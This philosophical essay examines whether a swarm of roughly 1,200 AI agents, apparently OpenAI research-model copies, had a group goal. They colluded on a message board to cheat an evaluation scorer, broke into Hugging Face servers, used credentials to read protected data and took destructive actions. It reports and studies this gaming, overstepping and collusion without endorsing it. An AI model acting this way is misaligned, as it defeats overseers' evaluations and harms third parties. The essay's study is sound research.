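Suppose that on the morning of 9 July someone had treated the swarm as one agent that wanted to get past the scorer and believed that the scorer read every transcript. That person could have predicted that the swarm would search for information about the scorer wherever it might be, use members with little budget left for its most dangerous tests, and rush towards Hugging Face once there was a way in. They would also have expected members to contribute to the shared effort. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents living off the work of others while pursuing only their own tasks, although the agents could have tried to do so.

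This view's predictions get less accurate as they get more specific. A single agent looking for information about the scorer would have wanted 49903 to leave its script in place, but 49903 deleted it. A single agent also would not have overwritten its own files, and it would have spared EARLY[big], whose large budget allowed a lot of further work, and sacrificed one of the many agents that were about to stop anyway.

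If each agent wanted to pass, held the same mistaken belief about the scorer and cared a little about its peers, we would expect the search for the scorer, the sharing, the rush to Hugging Face and some sacrifices even without a group agent. Treating the swarm as one agent is quicker than following 1,200 of them, but it is harder to tell whether it predicts anything that following individual agents would miss, because the published analyses explain events after they happened. A fairer test would give two forecasters the first two days of messages and ask them to predict the third, but let only one of them consider what the swarm wanted.

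Critics of group agency object that tests like this count too many groups as agents. Traders in a market can look as if they are jointly seeking a price, and a mob can look as if it wants to get into a palace. List answers that we should attribute goals to a group only where this explains something we couldn't explain otherwise, and he excludes the pedestrians and the strikers on this ground. Pettit distinguishes groups by how they are organised. Some consist of people who merely have something in common, such as an even telephone number. Others are networks, such as internet chat groups, whose members deal with one another without doing anything together. In his view, only groups that act on a shared purpose are candidates for having a mind, and to have one they must also hold themselves to their earlier judgments.

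The board seems to have moved along this scale. On its first evening, it was full of questions and requests for help, like a chat group. Two days later, it had a common purpose and was fairly organised. This change addresses the objection that any crowd would qualify as an agent, but it leaves open which group we should count. Agents with identical tasks formed their own teams, other teams maintained the altered targets, and some agents never worked on anything that PHASEONE[big] had started. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received assignments that could be traced back to it. If the whole board was an agent, some of these teams may have been agents too, with conflicting goals.

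A company divided into departments is still one company, and its charter and accounts department make clear where it ends. The board had nothing like these, so when EARLY[big] wrote that its sacrifice would produce information "for team", it may have meant all 1,200 agents or the handful working on the scorer.

### "Please honor commit"

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts with the example of two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to object, because by setting out together they have made what Gilbert calls a joint commitment. Each owes it to the other to play their part, each has the standing to demand it, and neither can end the commitment alone. For Gilbert, people who are jointly committed form a "plural subject", and the group can have an intention that none of them has personally. Michael Bratman, by contrast, explains shared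 intention in terms of the plans of individuals.

A joint commitment requires each party to show openly that it is ready to be bound along with the others, and all of them must know that everyone has done so. The commitment can therefore show in what people say, as when they reproach each other for letting the group down, apologise to the group, or ask to be released instead of just leaving.

The exchange with KAM1196A, which had promised to bring down its target, shows several of these traces. When ARVO36861B told it to "please honor commit", KAM1196A didn't dispute that ARVO36861B was entitled to ask. It had tried to postpone the test instead of calling it off, as we would expect from an agent that felt bound by its promise. A purely selfish agent would have had no reason to use the word "fairness" in its private reasoning, since no other agent could read it.

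In other posts on the board, agents also wrote as if they had obligations to one another. Some apologised to the board for false alarms, and the agent whose work had been overwritten blamed somebody "reckless or malign", in the investigators' paraphrase.

But an ordinary promise would explain most of this. If I promise to lend you my car, I owe you that and you can complain if I don't do it, but we don't become a plural subject. KAM1196A had promised to run a particular test. The published messages don't show it and the others committing themselves together to a larger aim. ARVO36861B also didn't rely on the promise alone. It argued that KAM1196A would lose little by keeping the promise and that others would benefit, though someone who is owed something doesn't strictly need to show that the other party will lose nothing by providing it. Both arguments also mattered to KAM1196A.

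KAM1196A's first reason for agreeing, different again, was that it thought it should "obey collective". This differs from the joint commitment Gilbert has in mind, in which walkers owe something to each other as equals. An agent that obeys the collective places the collective above itself. The exact wording of the plea is also uncertain.

Joint commitment may therefore fit some pairs and small teams, such as the one in which D stood in for B, but it fits the swarm as a whole much less well. Gilbert allows that very large groups can be jointly committed, even if their members have never met, but the members still have to make their readiness to commit known to each other. Using a shared board doesn't commit an agent to the aims of everyone else who posts there. Agents found the board one at a time and often began by asking for help with their own task. Many of them joined whatever work was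 under way, and some left without warning when their runs ended.

### Sacrifice without a group agent, and the reverse

None of these accounts makes sacrifice a condition of group agency. Judges A and B lose nothing when the court overrules them. Staff at a profitable firm may never have to give up anything they would mind losing, and List still counts such a firm among his best examples of a group agent.

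Sacrifice isn't enough to make a group an agent either. Strikers go without wages for each other's sake, sometimes for months, and List says that they remain a collection of individual agents. Someone who jumps into a river to save a stranger makes a far greater sacrifice than EARLY[big] believed it was making, but doesn't form a group agent with the stranger.

Sacrifice can make a group agent more capable. Because volunteers left scripts for the scorer, the swarm could learn things that no agent could have found out alone. This does not settle whether the swarm itself or its individual agents wanted the knowledge.

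The clearest evidence for a group goal would be a sacrifice like the one in Pettit's company, where the group gives up the money even though every worker thinks it shouldn't. The equivalent in July would be an agent that ended its run because the board had decided on it, even though the agent and most of its peers still thought it was a bad idea. The published quotations contain no such case. EARLY[big] and KAM1196A both had doubts, but each eventually judged the sacrifice rational. The permadeath agent comes closest, because the last reason it gave was "Team asks test", and its published reasoning doesn't show whether it thought the test was worth running.

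## The view that each agent pursued its own goals

On this view, the only goals on the board were those of the about 1,200 agents that used it. Each wanted to pass, some also wanted the others to pass, and "the swarm" is just a name for what they all did there. We can read the permadeath agent's "Team asks test" as one agent's reason for what it did, just as people often do something because their team asks them to, without anyone concluding that the team has a mind.

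The agents' wording gives this view some support. When EARLY[big] considered ending its run, it wrote "our chance" for its own prospects and "team" for everyone else. KAM1196A and the permadeath agent also distinguished their own interests from those of the others. An agent that thought of itself only as part of the swarm would have had less reason to make that distinction.

Anyone who holds this view has to explain why an agent with its own goals would give up its run. The agent may have had little to lose, followed a policy that serves its goals on average, or cared about its peers.

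### Agents with little to lose

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says that recruits typically had only a small budget left, which made it "more rational" for them to take part. An agent with a few minutes of work left is unlikely to solve a problem it has been stuck on for days, which explains why the volunteers were typically agents near the end of their budgets.

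Even an agent that gave up little by helping must have had some motive to help rather than sit idle, though that motive could have been very weak. An agent must have wanted the result at least enough to accept what it gave up. Someone who misses a flight to help a stranger must care a good deal about helping, but someone who holds a door open may hardly care at all. By their own estimates, most of the July volunteers gave up little, so they may have had only a weak motive.

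### A lottery among selfish agents

Selfish agents can also have a reason to agree to a sacrifice. Suppose 100 agents each have a 5 per cent chance of passing. If one gives up its run to test the scorer, the other 99 will each have a 50 per cent chance. They agree to draw lots to choose which one. Before the draw, each agent has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its run, so its overall chance of passing is 0.99 × 50 per cent, or 49.5 per cent. That is almost ten times its original chance, so an agent should want to join even if it cares only about its own result.

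The lottery would be worth joining even if the experiment were much less useful. With 100 agents, the risk of losing the draw is so small that joining is worthwhile if the lottery lifts the others from 5 per cent to anything above about 5.05 per cent.

A selfish agent that loses the draw will break its promise, because keeping it would cut the agent's chance from 5 per cent to zero, and the others' improved chances are no use to it. All the agents can foresee this, so none can rely on the agreement, and they may all stay at 5 per cent.

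A binding commitment would solve the problem by removing the later choice. For example, the agents could let a program end the run of whichever agent lost the draw. There is no sign that the board had anything like this. The closest thing was cryptographic signing, which could prove who made a promise but not enforce it. Agents began signing messages on 13 July, after one had accidentally impersonated another. Wijk and colleagues found 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents that had posted keys for checking signatures.

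A writer on LessWrong used a lottery of this kind to argue that the July sacrifices did not prove the agents were altruistic. According to the writer, selfish agents would have committed to the scheme if given the chance, so it was rational for them to follow through even though no lottery took place.

The writer compared this to a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A stranger who is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the stranger asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the stranger gives you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once you have seen the coin land tails, paying only costs you $100. An agent asked to end its run is in the same position as someone who has seen tails.

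### Acts and policies

Whether to pay the $100 depends on what a decision should optimise. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act will cause, so it keeps the money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes this as the standard theory among academics, but criticises it for recommending low-scoring choices in problems where high scores are possible.

In one of these problems, two exact copies of an agent must each decide whether to share a discovery. Sharing lowers an agent's own chance of passing by 2 percentage points and raises the other's by 10. Whatever the other copy does, an agent is 2 points better off if it keeps quiet, so two causal reasoners both keep quiet and gain nothing. But exact copies in the same situation will make the same choice. If they share, each copy's chance rises by 8 points, although neither copy's choice causes the other's.

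Under policy-based theories, an agent should follow the rule that would have been best to adopt in advance, taking into account all the situations it might have ended up in. Philosophers call this reasoning "updateless" because the agent doesn't revise its choice of rule when it learns which situation it is in. An agent that reasons this way pays the stranger and ends its run if it loses the draw, even if it is entirely selfish.

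The idea seems to suit a swarm of copies, but the July agents didn't all choose alike. In her interview with Patel, Cotra imagines 1,200 versions of one person in 1,200 rooms and says that seeing what one of them did would tell you a great deal about the rest. The July agents, however, had different tasks and budgets and had read different messages. Cotra says that 49903 first agreed to run its more ambitious test and then "chickened out", which is what a selfish agent would do after losing the draw.

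Recruiters picked agents partly by how much budget remained rather than by drawing lots, so an agent that started with a small budget was always more likely to be chosen. Such an agent would have agreed to this only if it had judged the scheme before it knew its budget. But its run hadn't started then, so it is hard to say whose self-interest the scheme would have served.

### Whether training favours such policies

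The LessWrong writer first assumed that reinforcement learning would favour agents that keep such commitments, because those agents do better on average. A commenter objected that many standard forms of reinforcement learning tend to produce causal reasoners instead.

In some of these methods, called "value-based", the system learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, then picks the action with the highest estimate. An agent that has lost the draw gets no reward if it ends its run and some if it carries on, so the system learns to carry on. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that the benefits of the agreement don't correct this because the estimate for a situation includes only present and future rewards, which leaves out whatever the agent would have gained if another agent had lost the draw.

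*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a formal result from 2021 by Bell and colleagues on environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. In these environments, value-based learners can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, so they may miss the best one. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that already follows it would have no reason to deviate at any step. A promise to end one's run after losing the draw isn't ratifiable.

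The writer accepted the objection, withdrew the claim that decision theory straightforwardly predicts the sacrifices, and now finds them somewhat mysterious.

The retreat was reasonable, but the objection isn't conclusive. The 2021 result concerns value-based methods, whereas developers often train language models with methods that adjust the policy directly. OpenAI has not published enough about the research model's training to show which results apply. Much also depends on what the training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes simple, unmodified learners that found the choice with the highest expected reward in two classic puzzles of this type. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the example of the two copies.

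The agents' reasoning is a bigger problem for the lottery argument. None of the published quotations mentions a bargain that all the agents would have accepted in advance. KAM1196A comes closest when it writes "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". But an aggregate is a total across agents, and an agent that cares about the total is not purely selfish.

### Caring about other agents

The simplest way to fix this view is to drop the assumption that the agents were selfish. An agent's own goal can be for its peers to pass, just as a parent can want a child to pass an exam.

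An almost perfectly selfish agent could still volunteer, without any unusual decision theory, if it cared slightly about its peers' success. Suppose an agent values another agent's pass at *w* times its own, and its sacrifice would produce *B* extra passes among the others on average. It should go ahead when *w* × *B* is greater than the chance of passing that it gives up. In the lottery, the other 99 agents each gain 45 percentage points, or about 44.6 extra passes in total, while the loser gives up a 0.05 chance of passing. The loser should therefore keep its promise if it values a peer's success at more than about one nine-hundredth of its own.

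Some of the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues published looks like this kind of concern. In their paraphrase, one agent wondered whether another agent's success would improve its own score, then decided that helping would be altruistic and that it had the budget to spare. A second agent thought it might be unfair to keep a vulnerability to itself when so many others had tasks and deadlines. A third decided to do some work for its intellectual value and because it might help a peer.

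Cotra says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the altruism was "not absolute", and that agents would accept a loss for a large benefit to the others but not for a small one. We would expect this from agents with a small but real concern for others. It also fits the recruiter's pitch to KAM1196A, which asked for a small sacrifice that would benefit hundreds. The pattern is plausible, but the public evidence for it is thin. Cotra mentions a number of agents that considered a sacrifice and decided against it, although 49903 is the only clear case in the published report, and its calculations were about its own pass.

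Concern for others was also far from the most common motive. An analysis agent labelled 100 agents' motives for attacking Hugging Face. Nearly all wanted information about the scorer, but only 21 showed an interest in helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours. These labels concern the attack rather than the sacrifices, and don't distinguish kindness from the hope of repayment.

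Altruism of this kind doesn't require a group goal. An agent that cared about its peers would be satisfied if each solved its own task alone and nobody used the board again, while an agent that cared about the swarm itself might want it to survive and grow. The published reasoning is sometimes ambiguous between the two, for example when an agent says that general capabilities could be useful to its "peer community".

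The LessWrong writer also suggested a test to tell altruists from agents that follow a policy. Somebody posts an offer on the board and then rolls a die. If it lands on one to five, they help the swarm get past the scorer, but only if they predict that the swarm would have done them a favour on a six. If it lands on six, they ask for the favour and give nothing in return. Agents that then do the favour are acting on the policy that was best before the roll. Causal reasoners that merely care about each other would refuse, because the favour can no longer help any of them. Nobody has reported running such a test. It would need a comparison version without the offer, since agents might do the favour just because somebody asked.

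### Trade and free-riding

Helping in order to get something back is reciprocity, which doesn't require caring about the other side. In a blog post on AI swarms, Redwood Research distinguishes agents that contact others to get help from those that do so to offer it. It finds that OpenAI's agents seem to have wanted help at first. OpenAI reports that agents later offered their expertise in exchange for help elsewhere. In one trade, two agents agreed to look after each other's altered targets in case either crashed.

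Wijk and colleagues found that such explicit trades made up a very small minority of the activity on the board. Agents usually gave away information and tools without any clear benefit to their own task.

Some agents may still have expected to benefit indirectly. OpenAI quotes one that was considering doing research for a peer. It noted that "our task doesn't benefit", but added that the collective "may yield generic route if someone frees time", meaning that a peer with time to spare might find a method that everyone, including the helper, could use.

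A method like that would be a public good, since agents could use it whether or not they had worked on it. Selfish agents usually have a reason to free-ride, using a public good while leaving the work to others. On the board, a free-rider might have concentrated on its own task while urging others to work on projects of general use. Wijk and colleagues didn't observe this. Agents preferred work that would also help with their own task, and a small fraction worked only on that task, but many joined a shared project without much thought about whether it would benefit them.

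This is weaker evidence of altruism than it may seem. None of the investigators' twelve searches through the full set of transcripts looked specifically for free-riding. Most of the agents on the board had problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Free-riding benefits an agent that has something better to do with its time, and these agents mostly didn't. An agent with a hopeless task may serve its own goals best by joining the search for a universal cheat.

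Self-interest can therefore explain much of the cooperation, but it explains the sacrifices less well. An agent whose run has ended can't receive help in return or use a discovery. At most, it could have been returning help it had already received, which may be part of what KAM1196A meant by "fairness". But an agent that returns help when nobody can punish it for failing to do so cares about something other than its score.

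### Acting together without a group mind

Anyone who holds that only individual agents had goals has to explain how hundreds of them acted together. Some philosophers answer that a shared intention is a structure of ordinary intentions and other mental states, each of which belongs to an individual. Butterfill (2025) calls this the reductive strategy.

Michael Bratman's theory is the best known of these. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman argues that creatures able to plan their own activities over time need only a few further elements to act together on a small scale. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it together, and that they do so partly because the other intends it too. This rules out tricking the other person into it. They also intend their detailed plans to fit together, so one doesn't plan to paint everything red while the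 other plans to paint everything blue. They adjust to each other as they work, and each keeps the intention only as long as the other does. Their intentions interlock, because each refers to the other's, but no third mind intends to paint the house.

The agents that looked after each other's targets fit this description well. Each had a plan that included the other's plan, and each had reason to continue only while the other did. A sacrifice can fit too. One agent leaves a script behind and submits, another watches for the message, and both intend that together they learn how the scorer works this way. Bratman's painters can have different reasons for painting, so a selfish agent and an altruistic one could share a plan.

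The theory applies less well to the whole board. When one agent found the board, it wrote, "Maybe we should join reset orchestration lane." It may have wanted to be useful, but it could hardly have had intentions about the plans of hundreds of agents it had only just discovered. Agents also got in each other's way. OpenAI quotes a complaint that another agent was blocking a queue with its processes and had "ignored our pause requests". A clash alone doesn't rule out shared intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out that Bratman requires people to intend that their plans fit together, but doesn't explicitly require the plans to do so. But ignoring repeated requests suggests that the agent lacked this intention.

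Kirk Ludwig's less demanding account of group action can cover the whole board. In *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016), he argues that a collective action is a single event with several agents and needs no group agent. On this account, "I sang the national anthem" means that there was a singing of the anthem and I was its agent, and "We sang it" means that each of us was an agent of that event. "The swarm broke into Hugging Face" can therefore be true because about 700 agents each contributed to the break-in, even if the swarm itself is not an agent. The account also covers collective actions that nobody intends, such as hundreds of people wearing a path across a lawn by taking a short cut. For a group to share an intention, Ludwig says, each member must intend that they bring something about together. According to Blomberg, in *Review of Kirk Ludwig, From Individual to Plural Agency,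 Collective Action*, Ludwig builds all this from the same materials as his theory of individual action.

This removes one reason to believe in a group agent, because we can describe what the swarm did without attributing goals to it. It doesn't refute List, whose argument concerns explanation rather than grammar. If we could predict some of the swarm's behaviour only by attributing a goal to the swarm, being able to rephrase our sentences wouldn't show that the swarm lacked that goal.

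Neither Bratman nor Ludwig explains why an agent would give up its run. Their theories describe how individuals with intentions can act together, but not why each individual has the intention.

### What is hard to explain about EARLY[big]

The individual view works best for ordinary activity on the board. It explains why agents searched so hard for the scorer, why recruiters approached those with little time left and why 49903 withdrew. It can also explain KAM1196A's behavior by treating it as an agent that valued its own run, cared somewhat about others and felt bound by a promise.

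EARLY[big]'s behavior is harder to explain this way. Its budget was very large, so it lacked the usual reason for having little to lose. It first worried about forfeiting its chance and later decided that it might have almost none. The only published message between these two thoughts urges it to go ahead but includes nothing about whether it could still pass. Being poisoned gave it a reason for pessimism, but it was already poisoned when it first hesitated. It may have had other reasons that the investigators did not publish.

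Concern for its peers doesn't fully explain the decision either, because EARLY[big] could have worked for the others until its budget was nearly gone and left its script then. Stopping at once was justified only if the information was very urgent or worth more to the others than all that work. In its published reasoning, EARLY[big] didn't consider what its budget could have done for the team or whether to wait, whereas KAM1196A asked for two more hours.

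The individual view must still account for the pressure from other agents. Its defender can say that EARLY[big] wanted to do as the others asked, which makes the view true but nearly empty, because if an agent's own goal can be whatever it was last asked to do, every action serves its own goals. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them. Bratman's theory is also hard to apply here, because partners in a shared plan have to act through each other's intentions, and it is unclear whether the messages persuaded EARLY[big] or merely triggered its action.

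The view also doesn't explain where the altruism came from. Among 1,200 strangers, we would expect some to be generous and others to contribute as little as they could. The investigators saw many agents help and noticed none that free-rode. About nine in ten of the agents ran on the same weights, which would explain why so many showed concern for their peers, even if each agent's concern was its own.

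## The view that the goal belongs to the model behind the copies

If about nine in ten of the agents ran on the same weights, it may be a mistake to look for goals in each agent separately. On the third view, the goal belonged to the model, and EARLY[big] was like one of many boards in a chess exhibition. A grandmaster who plays forty opponents at once may resign a hopeless game to have more time for the others. The boards have no aims, and the player resigns that game to get a good result across all of them.

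The copies share a policy, the rule that determines how likely an agent is to take each action, given what it has read. The weights fix this rule, and each run applies it to a different task and different messages. When a run ends, the policy is unchanged and other runs go on applying it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so if all of them counted towards one average, a single lost pass would lower it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. By that measure, EARLY[big] gave up almost nothing, whatever its own prospects were, though its large budget still made it an odd choice for self-sacrifice.

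Unlike the grandmaster, who can see every board, the copies know only what they read in each other's messages. They are more like a player who arrives at each board with no memory of the other games and finds a few notes there. That player could still have a habit of resigning whenever a note explains that resigning would help in another game. The view therefore doesn't require the copies to share a memory, but its supporters must explain how the model acquired such a habit.

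### Paying every agent for the team's result

Suppose five copies each work on a separate problem and each has a one-in-five chance of solving it, so on average they solve one. Now suppose one copy can spend its run finding something out, which makes it fail its own problem but lets the other four succeed.

| | All five work alone | One fails so that four succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1 on average | 4 |
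| Reward of the copy that fails, if each is paid for its own answer | 0.2 on average | 0 |
| Reward of the copy that fails, if each is paid the total | 1 on average | 4 |

Training makes the sacrifice rarer if it rewards each copy for its own answer. If each copy instead receives the group's total reward, the one that fails gets four times what it would have got by working alone, and training makes the sacrifice more common. The update changes weights that all five copies share, so every copy becomes more willing to make the same sacrifice, much as kin selection can spread a tendency to die for one's relatives.

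A smaller benefit would also be enough. Five copies with a 20 per cent chance each solve one problem on average, and so do four copies with a 25 per cent chance. Anything that lifts the other four above 25 per cent therefore more than makes up for the lost run. On easy problems, no discovery could make up for it, because five copies with a 90 per cent chance each would solve 4.5 problems on average, while the remaining four could solve at most four. A model trained this way should learn to give up runs when problems are hard, and the July board was full of problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

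Team reward also removes the incentive to break promises that undermined the lottery among selfish agents. An agent that loses the draw now gets more reward by keeping its promise, because the others' successes count towards its own reward. Even a learner that considers only the rewards that follow its acts can therefore learn to make the sacrifice, without reasoning about what it would have agreed to in advance.

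### "Team spirit" in OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a reward of this kind years before the incident. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, controlled a team of five characters, called heroes, with five copies of one neural network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the rule that divided the rewards:

*r* = (1 − *τ*)*x* + *τm*

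Here *x* is what a hero earned by itself, *m* is the average for the five heroes, and *r* is the reward the hero receives in training. *τ*, which OpenAI called "team spirit", runs from 0, where each hero keeps what it earned, to 1, where all five receive the average.

The formula shows how much teammates must gain from a sacrifice before training will favour it. If a hero gives up *c* and its teammates gain a total of *B*, its own reward changes by −(1 − *τ*)*c* + *τ*(*B* − *c*)/5. This is positive when *B*/*c* is greater than (5 − 4*τ*)/*τ*. With a team spirit of 0.3, the teammates must gain almost 13 times what the hero loses. At 0.8 they must gain more than 2.25 times as much, and at 1 any net gain for the team is enough. OpenAI began its second training of the system with a team spirit of 0.3 and started raising it to 0.8 after 13 days.

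It began low because team reward makes it hard to tell which hero did well. A hero that played badly may get a high reward because a teammate played brilliantly. The five copies in the example have the same problem, since luck alone would typically move their total up or down by about 0.9 answers. Training would soon pick up a sacrifice that turned one correct answer into four, but it would need hundreds of trials to pick up one that added a twentieth of an answer. Long runs make this worse because a single final reward has to serve as feedback on more decisions, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*.

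Team reward would therefore be more likely to teach a rough habit of sacrifice than good judgment about when to sacrifice. That fits EARLY[big]'s apparent failure to weigh other uses for its budget. But OpenAI Five was a game-playing system, and its history shows only that OpenAI knew how to use team reward.

### Why the habit might outlast the shared reward

In July the agents didn't share a reward, and their runs weren't used to train the model. A model that helped only when rewarded for the group's success would have had no reason to help.

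However, training makes a behaviour more likely in situations like those where it was rewarded, rather than writing the reward formula into the model. Similarly, someone who grew up where everyone tips may leave a tip in a town they will never visit again. To an agent, the July board would have looked much like a team exercise, with a hard problem, other agents at work and messages asking for help. The main difference was how the scores were added up, which the board would not have shown.

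If a model's training included cases where an agent lost its own reward by helping and gained nothing in return, the model would learn to help only when rewards are shared. Such cases may have been rare. OpenAI turns on its multi-agent features for only a fraction of training and evaluation samples and intends to keep agents isolated in most settings. An isolated agent has no one to help, so samples with isolated agents would have done little to discourage helping when rewards aren't shared.

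### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI trains its frontier models to collaborate through a tool that lets a model start a few subagents, give each of them part of the job and exchange information with them. In rare cases, agents in training also collaborated without access to the tool. Often one agent left a note in shared infrastructure as a reminder to itself or to test something, and another found the note and realised that it was not alone. In one run on 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a message asking others to upload it.

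OpenAI believes this began as generalisation from the tool. The models had learned that working with other agents helps, and they started doing it in settings where nobody had invited them to. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The research model was also in training while the earlier message board existed, so it may already have had some practice by July.

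This explains why agents looked for one another and shared what they knew, but it doesn't explain sacrifice. Suppose training scores an agent on its own answer. In a simple scheme that Zhang describes, every step of a run gets the same credit, *R* − *R̄*, the reward for the run minus the average reward. If the agent spends a few steps helping a peer and then passes, training reinforces the help along with everything else, even though it didn't help the agent pass. If the agent fails because it helped, training discourages all its steps, including the help. Individual rewards can therefore accidentally reinforce help that takes only a few steps, but they should train sacrifice away.

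### The conjecture about shared scores

One conjecture would fill this gap. A LessWrong writer, not the one who proposed the lottery, suggests that OpenAI trained the research model in groups where each agent submitted its own answer, possibly to a different task, and received the sum of everyone's scores. An agent would then have had a score of its own to lose, but could still have earned more in total if losing it raised the other agents' scores by a larger amount.

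OpenAI has said it trained the model for collaboration, but it has not confirmed that the agents shared scores, and it removed some training details from the account by Wijk and colleagues. The writer's other evidence is indirect and includes OpenAI Five, the agents that kept helping after solving their own tasks, and the less smooth cooperation in Anthropic's swarms.

OpenAI's description of its training doesn't fit well with the idea of separate tasks. OpenAI writes that its multi-agent systems communicate "on the same task", and it describes the July collaboration between agents with independent tasks as a departure from what the models typically saw in training. If that description is complete, no training run deliberately rewarded one agent for another's success on a different problem, and the July agents extended a habit from joint work to separate work. But OpenAI was summarising,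 and the word "typical" leaves room for exceptions.

### Which methods reward the subagents

Training agents on joint work might be enough to teach them self-sacrifice, depending on how the training assigns rewards. In many systems, an agent called the orchestrator divides up a job, starts subagents and combines their results. Zhang collected 84 works on training such teams and on related topics. Ten use a shared reward, four reward agents individually, seven reward the orchestration and 15 combine several kinds of reward. Most of the rest don't concern reward design. Zhang chose the works by hand, so these counts don't show how common each approach is among AI companies.

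Two of the published methods, WideSeek-R1 and M-GRPO, appear to train subagents on the orchestrator's result. WideSeek-R1 coordinates large searches by many subagents in parallel, and M-GRPO trains a main agent together with its helpers. A subagent can still earn a reward if the lead it follows turns up nothing useful, as long as the final answer is right.

Other methods don't pass the orchestrator's reward down to the subagents. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to manage up to 100 subagents. Zhang gives the orchestrator's training reward as *r*_perf + *λ*₁*r*_parallel + *λ*₂*r*_finish. The first term rewards good performance on the task, and the other two encourage working in parallel and finishing subtasks. In Puppeteer, another system, the subagents' weights stay fixed, so no reward could train them. Training of this kind might teach a model to use up other agents'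 runs freely, which resembles what the recruiters did in July more than what the volunteers did.

Zhang notes that OpenAI has not published how it trains the agents in Codex, its coding product, so outsiders can't tell which of these methods its training resembles.

Even a subagent that shares in the orchestrator's reward usually has no answer of its own to submit. It may learn that its run is expendable, but it never has to choose between passing and helping another agent pass. EARLY[big] faced that choice and also had to decide when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. If training taught the model to end a run early for the team's sake, that was probably a by-product of rewarding something else.

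### Identifying with the swarm

A model might also help its copies because of what it takes itself to be. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* starts from *The Artificial Self* by Douglas and colleagues. According to the essay, they found that a language model can identify with its weights, the current run, the character it plays or its whole family of models. This identification is unstable and can change during a conversation about something unrelated if the user holds a particular theory of what AI systems are. It also affects what the model does, including in decisions that matter for safety.

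The essay's author argues that if a user can have this effect, other agents should have a stronger one, especially copies of the same model, because an agent also tends to imitate its peers. An agent that reads messages addressed to a "swarm" may begin to write as a member of one, which makes the next agent that reads its messages more likely to do the same. Agents that think of themselves this way might accept tasks that don't help them, copy one another and put the group first.

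The July agents did use the word "swarm". One noted in its reasoning that it had started with a hacking problem and that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". But they also wrote about "peers", "other agents" and "the collective", and "swarm" is an ordinary name for a large number of agents. The author proposes checking whether the language became more collectivist over time, and whether the agents that used collectivist language also acted collectively. Without those checks, it is unclear whether the word or the cooperation came first, because agents that were already cooperating would also have needed a word for the group. In the comments, a reader argues that the agents were more likely trading favours. The author agrees that this fits some of the quotations better and that only the full transcripts could settle the question.

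The idea also supports the model view less than it seems to. An agent that identified with its weights would care about copies that had never seen the board and would have no special concern for an agent on the board that ran on a different model. The reverse would be true of an agent that identified with the swarm.

### How the copies treated one another

The best-documented dealings between two copies are between the board's founder, PHASEONE10841, and its successor, PHASEONE[big]. When PHASEONE[big] appeared, the founder reasoned that it was a "New exact duplicate" with a large budget that "can take over research", and sent it a file of findings and projects. The investigators paraphrase PHASEONE[big] as calling the founder "my predecessor". An agent would behave like this if it wanted the work to continue and didn't mind which run continued it.

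But the agents used "exact duplicate" to mean an agent with the same task. Nearly all the agents on the board had the same weights, and in the published quotations none gives that as a reason for helping. The founder and its duplicate collaborated closely but kept track of which was which. The founder wrote "we" for itself and "they" for its duplicate, and PHASEONE[big] chose its name so that others could tell the two apart. After the handover, the founder spent some of its remaining budget on experiments of its own.

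Resets made the distinction between an agent and a copy less clear. When an agent's virtual computer reset, its memory went back to an earlier point, but its messages stayed on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. It had no more memory of writing them than it would have had of writing a copy's messages, but it treated them as its own, presumably because they carried its handle.

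Shared weights probably made cooperation easier. Agents often understood very short messages at once, without the background a person would need. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But agents can understand each other easily and still have competing goals, so this isn't evidence of a common goal.

Copies can also work against each other when they have opposing tasks. OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, so the network that controlled one team, or an earlier version of it, also controlled the other. Training subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's reward, so one team's gain was the other's loss. Copies that had learned to give something up for their teammates still fought hard against copies on the other side, so their sacrifices depended on being on the same team, not on having the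 same weights.

Agents also worked against each other in July, without anyone assigning them sides. OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data that other agents had been working to obtain. Another worried that a message might come from an agent "maliciously/spoofing". A defender of the model view can correctly reply that one policy may produce opposite behaviour in different circumstances, as a person might back a plan after one briefing and oppose it after another. But a policy that helps the swarm after some messages and obstructs it after others doesn't have the swarm's success as its goal.

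### Agents that ran on another model

About one in ten agents on the board ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that one of them repeated an exploit on a different Hugging Face server and another used a credential from the board to read protected data. The view that the agents cooperated because they were copies of one model does not easily explain why Sol agents took part.

Perhaps the agents didn't know which of the others ran on the same model. In the messages that Wijk and colleagues quote, agents compare their tasks and budgets but don't ask which model another agent runs on. An agent that helped everyone on the board would mostly have been helping copies of the research model, whether or not it meant to.

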